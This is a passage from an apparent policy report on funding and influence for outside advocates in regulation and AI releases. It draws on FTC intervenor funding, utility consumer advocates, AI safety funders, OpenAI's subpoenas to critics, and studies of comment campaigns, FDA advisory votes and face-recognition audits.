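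In 1980, Congress limited payments under the FTC's programme for funding participants to $75,000 per recipient per proceeding and $50,000 per recipient per year, and reserved a quarter of the money for small businesses that the rules would affect. Congress didn't abolish the programme, but Tobias reports in *Great Expectations and Mismatched Compensation* that the FTC stopped asking for money for it after that year. Fourteen federal agencies had tried paying participants by then, and most of the others stopped too. Some worried about the political climate under President Reagan, some doubted they had the legal power to pay, and Congress told others not to.

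An AI programme that depended on a yearly request from a government agency could disappear in the same way. Canada's programme has a firmer basis because the law requires it, though Parliament still votes on the money each year.

### Does paid advocacy change decisions?

Evidence from the FTC's programme can't settle this question. Only one of the seven proceedings Boyer studied in detail had produced a final decision when he stopped collecting data. Even where a rule matched what a funded group wanted, others had often asked for the same thing. He did find that the groups' lawyers questioned witnesses well and were often more experienced than the FTC's own. The FTC's commissioners were mostly enthusiastic about them, while its staff's reviews ranged from "terrific" to "fairly worthless".

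Electricity regulation has better statistics. Since the 1970s, 33 US states have set up public offices to argue for consumers when regulators decide how much profit a utility may earn. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, compared 1,349 of these decisions from 1980 to 2007, in states with and without such an office. In states with an office, regulators allowed returns on shareholders' money averaging 0.45 percentage points lower. For a utility with $1 billion of shareholders' money, that is $4.5 million a year. The average office's budget was $1–2 million in 2009.

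States that create an advocate may already be tougher on utilities, so simply comparing states with and without one could exaggerate the advocate's effect. Fremeth and colleagues reduced this problem by following states over time and using a statistical method designed to separate the advocate's effect from other differences between states. They also give an example of how an advocate can influence a decision. In 2006, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11%. A consumer group hired an expert who used another method to argue for a much lower figure. The regulators praised the expert's method and allowed 10.045%, slightly less than the 10.19% their own staff had recommended.

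This is good evidence that well-funded outsiders can influence a regulator, but these offices had advantages that AI outsiders lack. They were permanent, saw the evidence that utilities filed, and could appeal to a court. They also argued over a number that the regulator could adjust slightly. A decision to release a model is harder to adjust, though a developer could change how long hospitals get to prepare. A lower return is good for customers only up to a point, since a utility that earns too little may stop investing in its network.

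Michigan has evidence on grants to private groups. In one case, the utility DTE Electric asked to raise household rates by 13.9%, and the regulator allowed 6.38%. The state board that funds the groups credits two of them with saving customers $19.6 million, but it lists the full amount under each group. It does the same with $124 million from another case, so adding up the board's figures counts some savings twice. Other parties may also have argued for lower rates, so the groups probably don't deserve all the credit.

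Westbrook and colleagues treat Michigan as a success, and the outcome for DTE's customers suggests the grants were worthwhile. But some of the authors work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which claims this kind of money itself. In July 2025, it was waiting for California to rule on two claims totalling about $188,000.

### Who funds outsiders on AI?

AI has no comparable system of intervenor funding. Outsiders rely on government grants and on money from foundations and developers, and most of this funding pays for research or general community work.

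| Source | Money | Who selects | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Research on keeping AI under control |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Ten US foundations | Democracy, education, work, culture and security |
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million planned for one call in 2025 | Its own staff | Technical safety research |
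| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Safety research and testing |
| People-First AI Fund | $50 million | OpenAI's foundation | US community non-profits |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million | Anthropic | Campaigning for AI safeguards |

The UK government started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million and access to computing. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first partners, and OpenAI later added £5.6 million. The AI Security Institute runs the selection, so researchers don't have to apply to OpenAI for its money. But the project isn't completely separate from the industry, because its expert advisers at launch included Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board committee that can delay a release.

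Humanity AI, announced in October 2025, is the largest of these and the least dependent on developers. Its members, which include the MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla foundations, pool some of their money and also make their own grants. Its funding averages $100 million a year but has to cover everything from schools to the arts, so a group that wants to read risk reports will compete with many causes that are easier to explain.

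Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been one of the biggest funders of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A researcher who wants to criticise Anthropic may wonder whether Coefficient Giving favours the company, though the investment doesn't show that it does. A field with few large funders has this problem even when the funders behave well, because an applicant who offends one has few others to try.

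Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran it at first. When Meridian closed, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, took over. The fund can still support good research, such as better tests for dangerous capabilities, but it is unlikely to fund someone who wants to stop a member's next release.

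OpenAI's People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million to 208 US non-profits in December 2025. Applicants needed an annual budget of between $500,000 and $10 million. The recipients can spend the money as they like, so OpenAI can't tell a youth centre or a local newsroom what to say about AI. But a group that hopes for a second grant may avoid signing a letter against the company, even if no contract forbids it. Outsiders wouldn't know that the group had held back.

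None of these programmes automatically pays someone with a serious objection to a particular model. The security chief might get a grant to study attacks on medical devices, but it would probably arrive months after the release she was worried about.

### Political money

Developers and their investors can also spend money to change who makes the law. Forlini reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed state AI laws. A super PAC is a US campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others.

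That is about ten times the size of the AI Safety Fund. The larger sum pays for campaign adverts, which can help unseat a legislator, while the fund pays for research, which can show whether a safety test was sound. Still, if an outsider persuades a legislator with good evidence, that legislator may then face millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, which is on the other side of this debate and campaigns for stricter rules. The money helps the campaign but makes it partly dependent on a developer. Opponents can say that Anthropic is paying for rules that would hurt its competitors. The campaigners may believe in those rules, but they would find it harder to criticize Anthropic if it weakened its own safety framework.

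### METR's computing credits

METR has done more than most groups to stay independent of the companies it reviews. It is funded by donations rather than payments from those companies, but it still accepts access and free tokens from them. According to KSL, METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that stopped giving them would raise the cost of that other work too.

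Donors could solve that problem by paying for the tokens. Access is harder to replace, because METR can get an unreleased model only from the company that built it. In its progress report to donors for March to June 2026, METR emphasises its "unprecedented access" to the companies' most capable internal models. If a company ended that access, METR would lose its evidence and some of its appeal to donors.

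This dependence hasn't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic publicly. Outsiders can't tell whether METR has ever softened its wording to keep a company cooperative, and its own staff might find that hard to judge. A law that gave qualified reviewers a right of access would help more than another donation, because a company could no longer punish a bad review by refusing access for the next one.

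### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Questions about funding can also become a way to pressure critics. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's restructuring.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home in August. Encode had campaigned for SB 53, California's AI safety law, and Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked his group for a list of everyone it had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

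OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case. He said several organisations had started opposing the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were working with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk didn't fund them.

As with Oldham's ballot initiatives, OpenAI could reasonably ask whether a competitor was behind its critics, but a list of donors would have answered most of that. The messages it sought about SB 53 had little to do with who paid Encode, and the Midas Project hadn't filed a brief in the case. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

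A subpoena can be expensive for a group with a handful of staff even if it produces nothing, because the group has to hire a lawyer, search its files and reassure the people who spoke to it in confidence. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project after the subpoena. Calvin said that Encode declined to hand over the documents and that OpenAI didn't pursue the matter, but he had a legal team to help him.

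Non-profits could make subpoenas about their funding harder to justify by publishing the names of their large donors. A group might name every donor who provides more than 5% of its budget, which would reveal a competitor secretly funding it at that level without exposing people who give $50. Judges could then limit subpoenas to questions the disclosures didn't answer.

### A levy with an independent board

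Developers could pay for outside scrutiny without choosing who does it, as Michigan's utilities already do. State law sets the total for grants to outside groups, about $2.1 million a year, and divides most of it among the large utilities according to their household sales. A five-member board appointed by the governor selects the recipients. Members can't have recent financial ties to a utility or belong to a group applying for a grant. The board pays up to 85% of a grant as the group spends it, and the rest after approving a final report.

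A 0.01% levy on AI developers with $100 billion in combined revenue would raise $10 million a year, enough to pay for more than 100 challenges at the assumed cost of $89,000 each. The amount would be trivial for the developers, and no single company could cut off a critic by withdrawing its share.

A voluntary pooled fund gives less protection. If four developers contribute, a researcher can criticise any one of them without depending on that company alone for a grant. But all four may dislike the same proposals, such as longer delays before a release, and any of them can stop contributing. A compulsory levy would keep them contributing, but only an independent board can prevent their shared objections from influencing who gets grants.

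The board would have its own biases. In Wisconsin, where the utility commissioners award the money themselves, advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that commissioners had treated environmental groups differently depending on their own politics. A governor or president could fill an AI board with supporters or opponents of the industry. Fixed terms and appointments by several bodies would make this harder.

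The board's criteria matter as much as its members. If it funded only people who wanted to delay releases, it would soon face the same attacks as the FTC did. It could instead fund affected groups that can't afford to take part, whatever their position on a release. These might include the security chief's hospital association and an association of small clinics that wants the new model sooner because its members can't afford security staff.

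## What do studies that measure influence find?

Paying for outsiders' work makes sense only if the work has influence, meaning that it changes a decision. Researchers can see what a decision-maker did, but not what would have happened without the outsiders. Most of the research is on US regulators, because they publish their drafts, the comments and the final rules, while AI developers rarely publish a draft.

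### Why a success rate can mislead

If the hospital security chief asks a developer to limit a model's hacking features to verified users and the developer does, she can't tell whether it had already planned to. In 2015, the head of the EPA told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported a proposed rule on protecting waterways. *Lost in the Flood?*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, reports that about 90% of the comments came from organised campaigns. The EPA soon finalised the rule, but it had proposed the rule itself, so it might well have gone ahead with far fewer supporters.

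Objectors also choose their cases. A hospital association that objects only when it expects to win will look more effective than a group that takes on nearly hopeless cases, even if that group's rare victories matter more.

Pressure can also work before a draft appears. Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic substances and found that regulated firms dominated the informal meetings with officials, according to *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* in The Regulatory Review. If a firm gets an idea dropped at such a meeting, a comparison of the draft and final rules won't show it. A developer might likewise abandon a feature because it expects an outcry, and critics wouldn't know they had influenced the decision.

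A small invented example shows how much the first problem can distort the figures. Two developers each receive 100 requests:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for changes it had already planned, all accepted | 60 | 10 |
| Requests for other changes | 40 | 90 |
| Other changes accepted | 2 | 18 |
| Acceptance rate | 62% | 28% |
| Changes that outsiders caused | 2 | 18 |

Developer A looks more than twice as responsive as Developer B, but outsiders changed nine times as many decisions at Developer B. Outsiders could discover this only by seeing what each company had planned before the requests arrived. The Oversight Board's 74% figure for Meta also doesn't isolate outside influence, since it includes recommendations that Meta says it was already following.

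### Four ways to look for influence

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the draft with the final text | What changed after people commented | Something else may have caused the change |
| Record what each commenter wanted and whether the decision moved that way | Who tends to get what they ask for | Some people ask for what was coming anyway |
| Trace a request through comments, emails and minutes | How an idea reached the final text | The records are often secret, and each case takes a lot of work |
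| Find a natural experiment, in which chance or an outside event gives only some people a say | Whether taking part caused the difference | Such events are rare |

Researchers often combine the first two. Software now also lets them compare the wording of thousands of comments and rules. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports that Maraam Dwidar used such methods and found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Matching words is an imperfect test of influence. An agency can adopt an idea in its own words, and two documents can share a phrase because both copied it from a statute.

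Good natural experiments on this subject are hard to find. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller's study of consumer advocates in electricity regulation comes close.

### Business comments on ordinary rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known study of who influences US rulemaking, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the final rules but other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

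Most of these proceedings drew few comments, with an average of fewer than 60 per rule. A later study, Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), examined more than 1,500 agency rules at a stage the public rarely sees, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews them. It found that a rule was more likely to change during the review when only business groups lobbied, but found no such pattern when only public interest groups did.

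Businesses may have more influence partly because they send more useful material. In the 90 EPA cases, regulated firms wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments, while groups representing the people the rules would protect sent only a few general ones. According to The Regulatory Review, courts make this imbalance worse because an agency has to answer detailed comments to survive a lawsuit.

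These findings don't prove that the changes were bad. A firm that points out an impossible deadline and a firm that wants to keep polluting both count as influential if the agency changes the rule as they asked. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to judge whether each change improved the rule, which is much harder than checking whether the text changed.

### Do mass campaigns work?

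In a mass comment campaign, an organisation writes a comment and its supporters send in copies, sometimes with a few words of their own. Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules proposed and finalised between 2012 and January 2017. They compared these with 417 comments that companies and other organisations had submitted themselves. For each rule, they recorded whether the final version was stricter or more lenient than the draft on up to five points, such as how many companies it covered and when it took effect. They then checked whether the rule had changed in the direction each comment asked for.

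The EPA mentioned about 80% of organisations' comments and about 80% of campaigns in its published responses. But it mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. The final rule matched an organisation's requests on 42% of the relevant points on average, compared with 26% for a campaign.

That gap may reflect who used form letters rather than how well they work. Regulated companies and their allies wrote 81% of the organisations' comments, while environmental groups and others who wanted strict rules ran 68% of the campaigns. The EPA's changes suited the companies' side better. Even among campaigns, the outcome matched 39% of the points made by that side and 16% of those made by its opponents. Once Balla and colleagues allowed for who wrote each comment and how long it was, the gap between campaigns and other comments was no longer statistically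 significant. The number of people who joined a campaign made practically no difference to the outcome.

In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord objects that this kind of study compares the Sierra Club's form letters with its lawyers' comments, although the letters are meant to strengthen the lawyers' case. Such a study can also count one alliance as dozens of separate campaigns. Judge-Lord instead grouped organisations into coalitions and scored each from −2 (the rule moved the opposite way) to 2 (the coalition got most of what it wanted).

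For example, 15 environmental groups that mobilised about 944,000 comments on the waterways rule scored 1. A coalition of three environmental groups got the same score on an air pollution rule without any campaign.

Across 228 coalitions, Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns increased success. The clearest result was that coalitions supporting the agency's draft scored about 1.5 points higher than those opposing it, though part of that gap is nearly automatic because agencies often publish the final rule with few changes. Larger coalitions also tended to do better. Unlike Yackee and Yackee, Judge-Lord found no clear advantage for business coalitions, but the sample consisted largely of contentious rules, where businesses face more opposition, and was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

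Public interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about a point lower than those that didn't. The same was true when Judge-Lord compared each organisation's scores across different rules. It seems more likely that these groups campaign hardest when they expect to lose, or when they mainly want to recruit members, than that campaigns backfire. In the *Conclusion* to this research, Judge-Lord accepts that the data can't separate the effect of a campaign from the reasons for launching it.

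The evidence for Judge-Lord's suggestion that campaigns work through politicians is weak. The chapter's abstract links success to support from members of Congress, but its regression estimates a gain of about 0.01 points for each supportive member, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The evidence for this route is better in one case, the FTC's proposed "Do Not Call" rule against telemarketing. Officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to block the rule. The officials told Judge-Lord that thousands of supportive comments "scared off" those allies. The comments may have saved the rule, but a study that counts changes between the draft and the final text would miss this.

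Campaigns can also get an agency to discuss a subject it might have left out. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* covers about 25,000 policy documents from 40 agencies. When comments had raised environmental justice, the concern that pollution falls most heavily on poor and minority communities, agencies were more likely to address it. But an agency can address a concern without changing the rule.

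### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug. The committee can also include patient, consumer and industry representatives. The FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. In the 298 cases where they could compare a vote with what the FDA did, the two matched 88% of the time. The results for new drugs were:

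| | After a vote for approval | After a vote against |
|---|---|---|
| FDA followed the vote, one year later | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| FDA followed the vote, by November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Median time to approval, if approved | 74 days | 700 days |

The second row leaves out eight votes that a later committee replaced. The 88% match is only about 10 percentage points higher than a committee would have reached by always voting yes, because the FDA eventually approved 162 of the 207 drugs in that row (78%).

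The votes against approval are more informative. The FDA rarely overruled one within a year, but by the end of the study it had approved a third of the drugs that advisers had voted against. New evidence may have arrived in the meantime, so these approvals don't necessarily mean that the FDA ignored the advice. In three cases, the advisers recommended waiting for the results of a trial. The FDA waited once and approved the other two drugs before the results.

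Even if the FDA's decisions almost always matched its advisers' votes, that wouldn't show that the advisers influenced them. The advisers may persuade the FDA, or both may reach the same conclusion from the same data. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA might organise a meeting to favour the decision it wants. But it can't always control the vote. In July 2026, FDA reviewers argued that the main trial of a melanoma treatment was "not interpretable", but the committee voted 10–3 to recommend approval, according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*.

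A simpler way for the FDA to avoid unwelcome advice is not to ask for it. It held 50 of these advisory meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the FDA held seven in 2025 and went against its advisers after three, compared with 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024. Seven meetings are too few to prove that the FDA's attitude had changed. If it still disagreed 16% of the time, it would go against at least three votes in seven about 9% of the time by chance. The fall in meetings is clearer. In September 2025, the FDA decided to phase out meetings on individual drugs. On 30 April 2026, its drug committees met for the first time in nine months (McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*).

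### What companies did after a public audit

The classic study of outsiders' influence on AI products concerns face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified people as male or female from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

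| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which were tested only in the second audit, did worse in it than any of those three, which suggests that public criticism made a difference. But Amazon and Kairos have no earlier results for comparison, so they might have improved too, from an even worse start. The first three companies could also have tuned their systems to do well on photographs like those in the test.

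This was a favourable case for outsiders because they could test the products themselves, they could express the flaw as one embarrassing number, and fixing it made the product better. Asking a company to give up sales is different. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition system only in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it's hard to say how much the audit contributed.

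Later research has been less encouraging. In *AI auditing* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Even when audits are compulsory, the public may not see them. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether it covers their tools, so the investigators couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking it.

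### What records of participation in AI leave out

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 AI projects that involved the public or other affected people. It includes only projects with a documented way for those people to influence decisions, such as what problem to solve or how to oversee the system, and excludes projects that offered only user testing.

People most often took part in defining the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57). Far fewer projects involved them in training a model (16) or developing it (9). A project could count at several stages. More than half of the projects came from the United States, the UK, Canada and Kenya. These figures don't show what is typical of AI as a whole, because Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and could include only projects with public records.

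The records contain evidence that people took part, including workshop reports, complaint channels, data licences and published responses to feedback. Most of it shows only that people had an opportunity to influence a project. A workshop report can show that 30 nurses attended without showing that the designers changed anything. A published response is more useful if it identifies what changed. Mushkani graded the evidence behind 98 of the 131 records as A, but the grade describes how well sources support the record, not how much influence people had. The study gives no count of projects in which participants' input changed a decision.

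### Which findings should apply to AI releases?

Supporting what the decision-maker already wants should also be an advantage in AI, perhaps a greater one, because a developer has usually finished the tests and chosen the safeguards by the time it announces a model. The security chief would have a better chance of getting medical devices included in the tests if she wrote before testing started.

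The value of detailed evidence depends partly on whether the recipient has a duty to respond, and AI developers have no such duty. Still, METR's criticisms led Anthropic to revise a risk report without a court order, so good evidence can have an effect when a company has agreed to listen. But METR had access that most commenters lack.

Mass campaigns mostly seem to have failed at the EPA, but it is less clear whether they would fail against AI companies. The law requires an agency to decide on the evidence, whereas a company can change course because it fears losing customers or provoking legislators. None of these studies tests whether mass campaigns sway companies.

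The business advantage probably carries over to AI laws and codes, because it comes from money, expertise and access to officials as well as from the threat of a lawsuit. But the businesses that benefit would mostly be developers. Hospitals are also large organisations, but a rule about early warnings would protect them, and in the EPA studies the side that the rules protected did worse.

Public audits should work best on flaws that outsiders can measure in a released model and that the developer can fix with an update. If a chatbot gives bad advice about insulin pumps, an embarrassing test result may be enough to get the developer to fix it. An audit after release is much less useful for a downloadable model that can help attackers, since nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it.

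The FDA results are the hardest to apply to AI. When advisers vote against a new drug, it is not yet on the market, and the company can spend two years collecting better evidence. An AI model would be obsolete long before then, so a delay that long would amount to a ban. An advisory vote on a model would have to lead to something quicker, such as a repeated test or a few weeks of restricted access. The process would also need a rule for when the developer or regulator must request a vote, because the FDA's advisers have no influence on drugs they aren't asked to review.
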